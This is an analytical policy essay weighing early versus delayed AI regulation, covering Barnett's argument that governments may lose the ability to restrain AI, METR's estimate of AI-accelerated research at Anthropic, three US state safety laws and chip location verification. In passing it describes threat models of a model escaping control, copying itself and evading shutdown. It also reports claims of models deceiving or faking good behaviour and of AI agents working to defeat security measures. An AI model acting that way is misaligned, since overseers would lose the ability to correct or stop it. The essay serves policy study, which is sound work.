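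When critics say there is no time, Rinehart replies that regulators already have robust tools. The fullest version of this reply rests on emergency powers, liability and fast legislation.

The June order is the best evidence on emergency powers. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. The company could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone within hours. The department probably used a procedure that lets it impose a licence requirement by letter, without the public consultation required for a new rule. A government can therefore stop a model very quickly while the model is on one company's servers.

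The power is less secure than the speed suggests. Rozenshtein thinks the legal basis is plausible, but doubts that using a model remotely counts as an export. Anthropic said the weakness was minor and that other public models shared it. If so, stopping two models would have achieved little. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download, so no such letter could withdraw it.

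Opponents of early regulation also object to the use of this power. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, an essay that opposes licensing AI models in advance, calls the order arbitrary and asks Congress for a law with clear standards and open procedures. Just Security points out that without broader rules, officials may have only private, one-off orders to rely on. A government that wants to wait and still be able to act fairly in an emergency therefore needs to pass some legislation first.

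Liability covers a different set of harms. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the United States has no federal liability law for AI. They also report that Florida has sued OpenAI over an allegedly defective product, and that courts are refusing to give chatbots the legal immunity that protects websites from suits over their users' posts. The European Union is extending strict product liability, which does not require proof of negligence, to AI systems. Liability suits can compensate victims and make companies more careful. They work best when the harm is limited, the cause is clear and the defendant can pay. A company cannot fully compensate the victims of a catastrophe that costs more than it owns, and victims may never identify the person who removed the safeguards from a downloaded model.

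The reply is least convincing when it relies on fast legislation, partly because Thierer himself predicts, in R Street Institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026), that the new Congress is unlikely to pass a comprehensive AI law and that the states will keep adding to a patchwork. A disaster could change that; Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But a law written that quickly after a catastrophe is likely to have the faults that Rinehart wants to avoid by waiting, and parts of the Patriot Act lasted for decades.

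The reply is good enough for many AI decisions. It works for biased hiring software, misleading chatbots and most other faults in services that a company can change or withdraw, and it gives some protection against a dangerous model that has not left its developer's servers. It doesn't work for published model weights. It works better for future chip sales than for chips already sold, and it gets harder to apply over time to the protocols that AI agents use. None of the three remedies can secure an agreement with a rival state, because no domestic law can make the other government sign.

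## The case for acting now: governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

Rinehart's case for waiting assumes that a government can still regulate later. Barnett doubts this for regulation that would slow or stop the development of more powerful AI. He thinks that without some early steps, governments will eventually lose the ability to impose it, even if they come to believe that the risks are unacceptable. He doesn't argue that they must stop development today.

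### What governments would need to be able to do

Barnett makes the question precise by assuming a particular regime, which he and three colleagues proposed as an international agreement in 2025. States would ban any training run that used more than a set amount of computing power, but people could keep using existing models. To enforce the ban, states would move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory to those sites. They would use monitoring equipment to check that nobody used the chips for a banned run. They would also restrict research into training powerful models with less computing power, since it would undermine the limit. Each state would let the others verify its compliance, because none would hold back for long without knowing that its rivals were doing the same.

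The aim is to prevent anyone from training a "catastrophically dangerous" model. Barnett uses the term for any model that could cause a catastrophe directly or do much of the work of developing such a model, and for any model that people could modify to do either. An otherwise harmless model would therefore count if it were extremely good at AI research.

He thinks slowing or steering AI would take much the same monitoring as halting it. But he accepts that this monitoring matters less to a government that relies on liability suits or on reports from companies. His argument therefore does not apply to most of the rules that Rinehart discusses.

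### Why a finished model is so hard to contain

The regime focuses on training because a finished model needs only a few chips to run. To contain a finished model, governments would have to detect forbidden work, such as designing biological weapons, on every small cluster, or confirm that the chips ran only approved models.

Deleting the model would not help, because nobody could verify the deletion. By Barnett's figures, the weights of leading open models take up about a terabyte, so a copy would fit on an ordinary portable drive. Tamper-proof records of the training run would help, but someone might still recover the weights from physical traces such as a chip's power use, and this would be much easier for the developer than for an outsider. Inspectors who arrive after training also cannot rule out that someone has already copied the weights.

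This argument is convincing about copies, but a hidden copy is more useful for some purposes than others. A model that could design a pathogen might need to run only once, whereas one that automated AI research would probably need to run in large numbers and test its ideas on many more chips, which would be harder to hide. Barnett similarly concedes that models that become dangerous only when people run them for a long time might need a cluster large enough that the regime would already monitor it.

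### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Barnett sorts his fifteen developments into four groups and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of chips | People learn to evade chip monitoring | States lose track of existing chips; states lose track of new production | |
| Limits on training | | Training spreads across many small clusters; research restrictions fail | Training becomes more efficient; new methods make the limits obsolete |
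| Dangerous models | | | A developer trains one; the weights get out; a model that can survive without people gets out |
| Politics | Companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; states will not enforce the rules | Society comes to depend on AI; geopolitics shifts | |

The five items in the last column all involve information that people have discovered or copied, which explains their ratings fairly well. Governments can change a policy or pay to collect chips, but they can't make people forget a training method.

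The developments can also lead to one another. According to Barnett, eight of the other fourteen could lead directly to someone training a dangerous model, which could then lead to its release. So the chips matter mostly because people might use them to train dangerous models.

Some developments leave governments with options, though often unpleasant ones. If developers learn to train dangerous models across many small clusters connected by the internet, states could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Barnett cites a 2026 paper on a model with 72 billion parameters trained this way on volunteers' machines. Kimi K3.1 Pro has almost forty times as many parameters. For a dangerous model that could copy itself and evade shutdown, he cites a study of measures as extreme as shutting down the global internet, and doubts that even these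 would be enough.

### How fast training gets cheaper

As better algorithms reduce the compute needed for training, the regime would have to keep lowering its limit, and dangerous training runs would eventually fit on clusters too small for anyone to monitor.

If the computing power needed for a run falls by a factor of *r* each year (Barnett cites estimates of 3 to 60), a run that needs 100,000 chips today will need 100,000 ÷ *r*ᵗ chips after *t* years, assuming it takes just as long to finish. It will need only one chip after ln(100,000) ÷ ln(*r*) years.

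| Chips needed for the same run | If the requirement falls 3-fold a year | If it falls 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.2 years | 1.1 years |
| 100 | 6.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 1 | 10.5 years | 2.8 years |

The regime would fail well before the last row, once a dangerous run fits on a cluster small enough that inspectors would probably miss it. The number of chips a run needs today matters much less than how fast that number falls. A run that needs 10,000 chips today would still take 8.4 years to shrink to one chip at the low rate, and 2.2 years at the high rate.

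There is good reason to doubt these dates. The figure of 60 comes from an article by Barnett's colleague Scher about "catch-up" progress, meaning how quickly it gets cheaper to reach a level of ability that someone has already reached. Developers who are catching up can copy published methods or train on a better model's output, but if the regime worked, there would be no dangerous model to learn from.

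Memory is another obstacle. The compressed weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro are far too large for one chip, and training takes more memory than running a model. Training on a single chip would therefore require much smaller models as well as faster learning. Research would also slow if developers had fewer chips for experiments. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers need computing power to test ideas, and that each improvement is harder to find than the last.

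Other errors in the calculation would make the date earlier. Someone willing to wait ten times as long could use a tenth of the chips, and chips are getting faster. The calculation also starts from the size of today's frontier training runs, but nobody knows whether a catastrophically dangerous model would need more or less computing power than that.

### AI that does the research

The estimates also assume that research continues at its historical pace. AI systems that did the research themselves could break that assumption and make research restrictions nearly useless. Few people can now advance the frontier, so Barnett thinks a government could keep track of them and interview them regularly. A secret state programme would struggle to recruit them unnoticed. Once a model can do their work, the programme needs only the model and some chips. Barnett thinks that restraining AI for more than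 a few months would probably require limits on research, so the arrival of such a model may be the earliest deadline in his paper.

AI already does a lot of the research and development at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed reporting how much of this work AI performs. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and had Claude investigate how staff carried them out. A separate Claude model then graded how automated each type of task was. Claude led about 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading meant that Claude did most of a task while people supervised, and none of the work was fully autonomous. Anthropic's own models did the grading, so the rapid rise is more informative than the exact percentage.

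A share of tasks doesn't show how much faster the research goes. The best outside evidence of the speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current speed-up.

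The main measurement, an index of benchmark scores, rose 1.9 times as fast as before, or 1.4 times as fast with models from all developers included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders cannot properly check the conclusion. METR found that AI alone could not yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of training. But it saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

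Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), by contrast, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research and development. It found that AI was automating some components, with people still involved. Both accounts could be true, since the two companies measure different things and may use AI differently. The faster company matters more to Barnett's argument, because it takes only one developer to create an automated researcher.

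The METR figures imply a very large change in how researchers work. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, reasons that progress comes from both better software and more computing power. If AI has doubled overall progress through software alone, software must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Software improvements in turn depend on several things, including researchers' labour and experiments. If those two matter equally, AI must have multiplied labour by the square of the software speedup, which is four to nine. Cotra raises this to about ten because the easiest discoveries have already been made. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelve.

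Faster coding alone could not produce such a gain. Thomas Kwa, also at METR, notes that if researchers spend half their time on other work that AI doesn't speed up, even instantaneous coding can at most double their output. For Cotra's figure to hold, AI would have to speed up nearly everything researchers do.

The AI Futures Project considered the METR assessment strong enough to revise its forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development, meaning roughly the point at which a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The group's own model gave February 2027 when limited to runs that matched METR's estimate of the current speed-up.

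These methods agree partly because they share evidence, most of it about one company. The forecasters also overestimated progress in 2025 and then underestimated it in 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75 per cent. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published that August, barely changed the forecasts. Even the group's most aggressive model then gave less than a 4 per cent chance that by November AI would be speeding up progress as much as they now think it is. Their date could easily be wrong by a year or more, but Barnett's deadline for restricting research would still be close.

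### Dependence and lobbying

Political obstacles build up more gradually. As companies, armies and households come to rely on AI, it becomes easier to see what would be lost by restraining it. Barnett expects voters to resist restraint if AI cures diseases or keeps them company, but he also thinks lost jobs and criminal misuse could lead them to support restraint.

Organisations can depend on today's AI without depending on better AI. A hospital, for example, could keep using its current models under the regime. The losses would fall first on investors who have paid for data centres in the expectation of further progress. Their stake is growing quickly. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that revenue at the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026.

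When states can't trust each other's monitoring, Barnett's last resort is to switch the chips off and let rivals inspect them. That would hurt the hospital too, and it would be far more expensive in an economy that runs on AI. Developing reliable monitoring now would reduce the need for such a shutdown later.

Company influence is one of the four developments that Barnett considers reversible. He expects AI companies to lobby against restraint, partly because their leaders tend to believe in the benefits of advanced AI and expect large personal rewards from it. The companies may also use AI to persuade the public, and he cites a report that one had apparently funded an AI-generated news site that attacked its critics. However, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a coordinated slowdown that would also slow his own company.

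### A deadline that nobody can see

The paper admits that no reliable sign marks the point of no return. Nobody knows how many missing chips would be too many, or how to tell whether a model could lead to a dangerous one. Barnett concludes that governments should act early instead of waiting for a signal that may come too late.

Anthropic's experience suggests that warning signals can be unclear even to the company developing the models. In August 2026 it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the report's private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low,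 but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had chosen that threshold in advance and had all its own data, yet it was still unclear whether the models had crossed it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

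So waiting for an unmistakable sign is a bad plan for a government. But the deadline may not be near. An invisible deadline could be next year or in twenty years. It could also have passed already, in which case the early steps would be wasted. In the illustrative model above, uncertainty about when the window closes was a reason to adopt protections with small downsides, but it is a much weaker reason to accept a ban with large downsides.

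The claim is also hard to refute as it stands. If governments can still restrain AI in five years, a believer can still say that the window is closing. People could have made the same argument for the pause proposed in the 2023 open letter, and by Barnett's own account the window was still open three years later. He could answer that it had narrowed, and that nobody can confirm the warning until it is too late to act on it.

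Parts of the argument are easier to test. Researchers can measure how quickly training becomes cheaper, how large a model people can train over the internet, how many chips are missing and how much research AI does. If the computing power required only halved each year, for instance, the number of chips needed would take 6.6 years to fall from 100,000 to 1,000, and governments could wait longer to act. The argument would be stronger if Barnett had stated which measurements would change his mind.

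### Whether the early steps are cheap

Barnett says that his recommendations would impose "relatively small costs today", but he doesn't estimate those costs, which vary widely. Requiring developers to report dangerous capabilities, protecting whistleblowers and paying for research on chip monitoring are fairly cheap. The United States and China could tell each other where their large data centres are, and could later stop sharing that information.

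Other steps have greater drawbacks. Barnett would restrict small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and have them rent computing power from large providers. A bank or hospital could then no longer choose to keep its data on its own machines, and the large providers would become more powerful, which could worsen the problem of company influence. He would also use export controls to keep chip-making equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspections. Manufacturers would lose sales, and a country cut off from the equipment might be less willing to negotiate. It would also have more reason to build its own industry, which would eventually disperse the supply chain that the controls are meant to keep concentrated. He also suggests resident inspectors, who would need an agency that would be hard to close later.

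These costs can determine whether keeping the window open is worthwhile. In the illustrative model, it would no longer be worthwhile at the lower risk of 10 per cent if it cost 10 instead of 3. Even at a cost of 3, it is worthwhile only to someone who puts the risk above 3.75 per cent. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* observes that anyone who finds it silly to worry about losing control of AI will also find costly efforts to prevent it silly. Barnett's emphasis on keeping options open doesn't avoid this disagreement about the risk, since an option to prevent something has no value if that thing will not happen.

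The benefits of the recommended steps are also limited, because none of them slows algorithmic progress, which Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse. Restrictions on research are left to the later regime. Suppose governments finished a perfect register of large chip clusters today. In two years, a training run that now needs 100,000 chips would need about 11,000 at the low estimate of algorithmic progress, and every site where it could happen would still be on the register. At the high estimate, it would need about 28 chips, and the register would probably not cover it.

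## The case for building the capacity to act and deciding later

Like Barnett, Winter and Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI believe that a government can wait too long, but for the more ordinary reason that competent regulators take years to prepare. Under their plan, "radical optionality," governments would hold off on heavy rules for now and prepare intensively to write good ones.

### Why the preparation cannot wait

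The plan rests on four assumptions. The first is that there is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The second is that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how to get the benefits while limiting the risks. The third is that any technology as militarily important as this will eventually need some government oversight. The fourth is that it takes years to hire experts, set up secure testing and write workable legal powers, so a government that starts only when the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late to respond proportionately.

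The fourth assumption separates this view from ordinary patience, and Winter and Bullock mostly assert it. Recent state laws suggest they are right. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 requiring outside audits of AI developers, but the audits don't start until 2028. California passed two laws on AI auditors in September. The state has until May 2027 to publish its criteria for approving auditors, and its compulsory register of them starts in 2029 (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). The audits and the register are fairly simple institutions, but both will start after 2027, the year in which the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect AI to replace the best human researchers.

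Winter and Bullock share much of Thierer's suspicion of regulators, and they think excessive rules on nuclear power did great harm. But hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons. If AI becomes about as important in war as nuclear weapons, governments will intervene even if libertarians object, and an unprepared government will probably do so clumsily. Bullock (2026) adds that AI companies may want competent regulators if the public suddenly demands action.

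Winter and Bullock reject the strict precautionary principle because requiring proof of safety in advance would block transformative AI for the foreseeable future and ignore the harm of blocking it. Some scholars defend the principle, arguing that even a tiny chance of human extinction outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock answer that AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, and that authoritarian states would continue the research if democracies stopped. Their answer shows that blocking AI could also raise the risk of extinction, but not that the two risks are equal. They ultimately rely on the observation that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run, which is a weak guide to an outcome without precedent.

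### What governments would buy

Most of the measures give officials better information. Companies would publish their safety policies and confidentially send more sensitive material, such as internal test results, to a federal agency. The Biden administration proposed a similar reporting rule, which Winter and Bullock estimate would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The government dropped the proposal after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. The measures would also protect employees who warn the government about a serious danger, even when nobody has broken a law, and would later add independent audits.

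Officials also have to understand what they receive. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, gets roughly ten times the funding of its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Winter and Bullock want Congress to establish the American center in law and fund it properly. They suggest a reserve corps of private-sector experts that the government could call on in an emergency. They also want federal standards for protecting model weights from theft, which the government could include in its contracts, because delaying a dangerous model's release achieves little if a foreign power already has a copy.

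The remaining proposals keep the law adaptable. California's SB 1047, a safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base of a leading model. An agency could have changed the $100 million threshold much faster than the legislature. For the same reason, Winter and Bullock oppose a broad federal ban on state AI laws before Congress has agreed on its own rules. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so it would be unlikely to lift such a ban soon.

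They argue for nearly unlimited public spending on the grounds that even a measure with a 95 per cent chance of achieving nothing is worth paying for, because the remaining 5 per cent could improve the most important invention in history. This argument works only if the improvement is large. The same reasoning would also justify many of Barnett's more burdensome steps, a conclusion they don't want and avoid by treating harm to innovation differently from costs to taxpayers.

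### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise, made in advance, to take a specific action if a specific event occurs. Winter and Bullock recommend such conditional rules as one way to keep regulation flexible. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). People who disagree about the danger can accept the same commitment, because those who expect dangerous models soon think it will take effect soon, while those who think the danger is remote expect it to require little more than some tests.

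Karnofsky's main example is an AI model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The novice might have a college education, six months and $50,000, but no relevant expertise. The developer's promises apply once a model gives such a person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 per cent, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer promises to offer such a model only where determined users reliably fail to get the advice, and to store its weights where terrorists are very unlikely to obtain them. If it can't do both, it must not release the model or even keep it.

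This promise means little without a way to test whether a model has reached the trigger. Researchers can't run the ideal experiment, which would have novices build real weapons. They could instead give volunteers a harmless pathogen that poses similar laboratory problems, but this is slow and expensive. Most tests in 2024 were simpler, such as exams in biology and chemistry. A model that fails an exam is probably far from the trigger, but one that passes may still be a poor weapons adviser. The Carnegie Endowment paper therefore suggests a buffer, with safeguards that apply once a model gets near the trigger. The company should also state in its promise what happens if a model passes the quick tests before the slow study is finished. Otherwise it will have to decide just as it is preparing to launch.

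Somebody must also have the authority to stop that launch. Under a voluntary policy, this is the company itself, perhaps with its board involved. An outside official would need access to the results and the legal power to act on them. The company must also have more to lose by breaking its promise than by keeping it. Karnofsky doubts that voluntary promises can keep companies from pursuing large profits for long. He suggests that early promises include an escape clause that applies when a rival that has made no such promise is close to building a better model. That may be fair to a responsible company, but it releases the company from its promise when competition is strongest and the promise matters most.

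In 2024 Karnofsky thought governments might be able to turn proven commitments into regulation in about two years. California has since made companies' promises enforceable, but it lets each company decide what triggers its promises.

### What the three state laws do

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). All three laws place their main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

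| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Outside audit | Not compulsory | Not compulsory | Every year |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

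*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of destroying more than $1 billion of property, in one incident. Before releasing a model, developers must publish a summary of their risk assessments. Normally every three months, they must also send the state's emergency office a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally. This second summary is probably the law's most valuable requirement for anyone worried about automated AI research, because a company could use a model that automates research for months before releasing it. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to manage those risks.

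New York goes further in two ways. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by the developers, that can add reporting duties without a new statute. This is close to the standing authority Winter and Bullock want, but the office's authority covers only information. The act also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement before developing or operating a frontier model in the state. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement mostly covers ownership and contact details, and the fine for not filing is $1,000 a day.

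Illinois adds an annual independent audit, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls a significant new obligation that neither California nor New York imposes. The audit checks whether a company follows its safety plan, so a company with a weak plan could still pass. The state's emergency agency receives the summaries about internal use, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). According to a timeline from the technology supplier Carahsoft, incident reports also go to the attorney general, who alone can enforce the law.

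*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a way to produce the evidence that later policy will need. The American Enterprise Institute, which also published Rinehart's case for patience, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Transparency laws like SB 53 have won support from people who agree on little else about AI, perhaps because the laws leave most policy decisions for later.

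Some of the gaps matter a great deal when the option to act can expire. In California and New York, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A company could therefore lose a dangerous model to a foreign government and have no duty under these provisions to report it until someone was hurt, when it would probably be too late to contain the copies. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators narrowed some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than a day.

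A company can also rewrite its safety plan. California and New York require it to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it doesn't need permission. A developer whose model is approaching a trigger in the plan could raise that trigger, as long as it explained the change and made no false statements. Both laws cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. At Barnett's lowest estimate of progress, a model that takes slightly more than that to train today would take about a third as many next year and fall outside the definition. California's technology department must review the definition every year but can only recommend a change.

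Moses notes that no California law sets a safety standard that a model must meet before release. New York's law and the Illinois audit do not set one either. Under these laws, officials can learn that a model is dangerous and fine its developer for breaking a promise, but they cannot block the model's release.

SB 1047, which California Governor Newsom vetoed, would have required AI developers to be able to shut their models down promptly. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that he revived the idea in a September 2026 executive order. Recommendations on a "kill switch" and on placing independent auditors inside AI companies were due on 16 November. The state lost two years but can still impose the requirement, at least for models that remain on their developers' servers. Doing so would take longer still, because new California laws usually take effect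 the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote for them to take effect sooner.

### Preparing as a way of not deciding

A government that has hired experts and collected reports can feel that it has dealt with the problem. Winter and Bullock say that real regulation may become necessary if transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing, but they name no event that would settle whether it has. A commenter on Bullock's article liked the plan but thought the harder problem was deciding when to use the option.

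*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows how people can put off such a decision. It imagines the promises people might have written in 2020, such as pausing development if AI appeared to deceive people or to fake good behaviour. It argues that models have since done, or nearly done, everything on its list, and that companies should therefore pause. Nobody made those promises, and some would have been foolish, since a weak model that lies in a laboratory is hardly a reason to stop an industry. But people get used to warning signs that arrive gradually. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites both apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI and cases of AI agents working to defeat companies' security measures. It responded by asking officials for recommendations.

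Conditional rules could meet this objection if a legislature wrote the trigger into law and made the consequence automatic unless it voted otherwise, so that delay would lead to action. Winter and Bullock's plan allows for such rules, but they don't draft one, and none of the three state laws contains one. Even a firm trigger could come too late. When *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* suggested if-then promises between countries, a critic asked whether the plan was to "race to the brink and hope you can actually stop". A buffer between the trigger and the danger point helps only if progress is slow enough for tests to catch a model within it.

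### Powers that outlast their purpose

Winter and Bullock acknowledge that regulators given new powers may see reasons to use them everywhere. They reply that most of their proposed measures give officials knowledge, which is hard to abuse, and that elected politicians can supervise the rest. They deliberately leave out broader emergency powers. They say the Defense Department appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish Anthropic over a contract dispute, though a government might need those powers in a real emergency. They also suggest that governments use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

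Political supervision is less reassuring when the politicians are the ones abusing the power. Another reader of Bullock's article pointed to a Supreme Court ruling of June 2026 that members of the Federal Trade Commission serve at the president's pleasure, and doubted that an expert staff could flourish under those conditions. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, sees a further problem. Creating an agency with the power to make rules is itself hard to reverse, because taking the power away requires another political fight. He would start with institutes that can hire well and publish advice but can't compel anyone, and give them more power later if they earn it. (Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and discloses a financial interest in the company.)

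The drawback of this caution is that an institute without powers couldn't stop the launch in the weapons example. A government that relied on one would still have to pass a law during a crisis or improvise an order like the one in June. Winter and Bullock explain in detail how to detect a problem but say much less about how to respond. A narrow power to delay one model's release for a few weeks, with court review and an expiry date, might fill some of that gap without giving officials control of the whole industry.

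### The options that preparation does not save

Winter and Bullock say their measures would put only a negligible burden on AI companies. That is fair for reporting and whistleblower protection, both of which Barnett recommends. But the plan contains no register of AI chips and no rule about publishing model weights. It preserves a government's ability to understand AI and to legislate, but does not limit the spread of hardware or models.

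Keeping control over either may require steps that companies and their customers would notice, such as tracking chips or delaying the publication of some models. The two views disagree on whether to take such steps before the danger is clear. Winter and Bullock expect better information to show when regulation is needed, and think a government with good institutions will then have time to respond. Barnett doubts that any clear sign will come in time, so he would accept some harm to trade and innovation now. Winter and Bullock consider the most sweeping proposals, such as a treaty against frontier AI or a moratorium on data centres, bad policy with no realistic chance of passing soon, and say that people who want such measures should support radical optionality in the meantime.

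Someone could accept the advice to build the capacity to act and decide later, but still find it insufficient for a particular option, since building that capacity is worthwhile only if it keeps the option open. For AI chips, that depends on how much a government could still control after companies had installed millions of them with no way to check where they are or what they are doing.

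## Can controls be added to AI chips after the chips have spread?

Many proposals for controlling AI rely on hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions in a chip or its firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip) that report or limit where or how someone uses it. Some of these mechanisms need only new software, which a data-centre operator can install on ten thousand chips overnight, so a future government could still apply them to many of today's chips. Others have to be designed into the chip before it is made, because nobody can change its circuits afterwards.

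### Finding a chip by timing its replies

The most developed proposal is location verification, or checking where a chip is. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. The server checks the signature to confirm that the reply came from the right chip, and measures how long the reply took. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be.

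Suppose a company says that its chips are in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and the server is nearby in Singapore. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If a chip's reply arrives after 5 milliseconds, the signal took at most 2.5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 500 kilometres. Even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 kilometres per millisecond, the chip would be within 750 kilometres. The chip is therefore not in Shenzhen, in southern China, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore. A reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds by fibre.

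A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, because the network may be busy. An owner can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it look nearer without getting around the protection of the secret key. For this reason, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the policy institute IAPS, describes timing as harder to fake than GPS. IAPS expected a software-only system to cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

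*Tracking AI Chips*, a newer study published in September 2026 by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, is more cautious. It found that timing checks would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. It described the cost as "feasible but non-trivial" and said that the shortcomings had received too little attention. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, which corresponds to an error of only a third of a millisecond in the signal's round trip. That is accurate enough to identify the country in most cases, but not to tell neighbouring data centres apart, and it can't show who is using a chip. CSET therefore wants physical inspections to follow up the leads.

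An engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another way to notice that chips have moved, in which machines regularly confirm that their neighbours are still there. An inspector would learn that the group was still together, but not where it was. To avoid detection, a smuggler would have to move the whole group.

### Attestation, licences and checks on the work itself

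Attestation lets an outsider identify a chip and check what software it is running. The factory gives each chip a unique key. When the machine starts, the firmware calculates a short fingerprint of the software it loads, and the chip signs that fingerprint. The outsider compares it with the fingerprint of approved software. Nvidia, which makes most of the leading AI chips, uses attestation in its location tool. But the company supports it only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, Voltgrid News reports.

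An operating licence goes further, because it can stop the chip. The licence is a signed file that lets one chip perform a set number of calculations. A counter runs down as the chip works, and the owner needs a new file when the counter reaches zero. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a design that spreads 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each able to block essential circuits. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up about half a per cent of the 80 billion on Nvidia's H100, from the generation before Blackwell. The blocks would evidently fit, but nobody has shown a working prototype, and they would have to resist tampering by owners with physical access to the chip for years.

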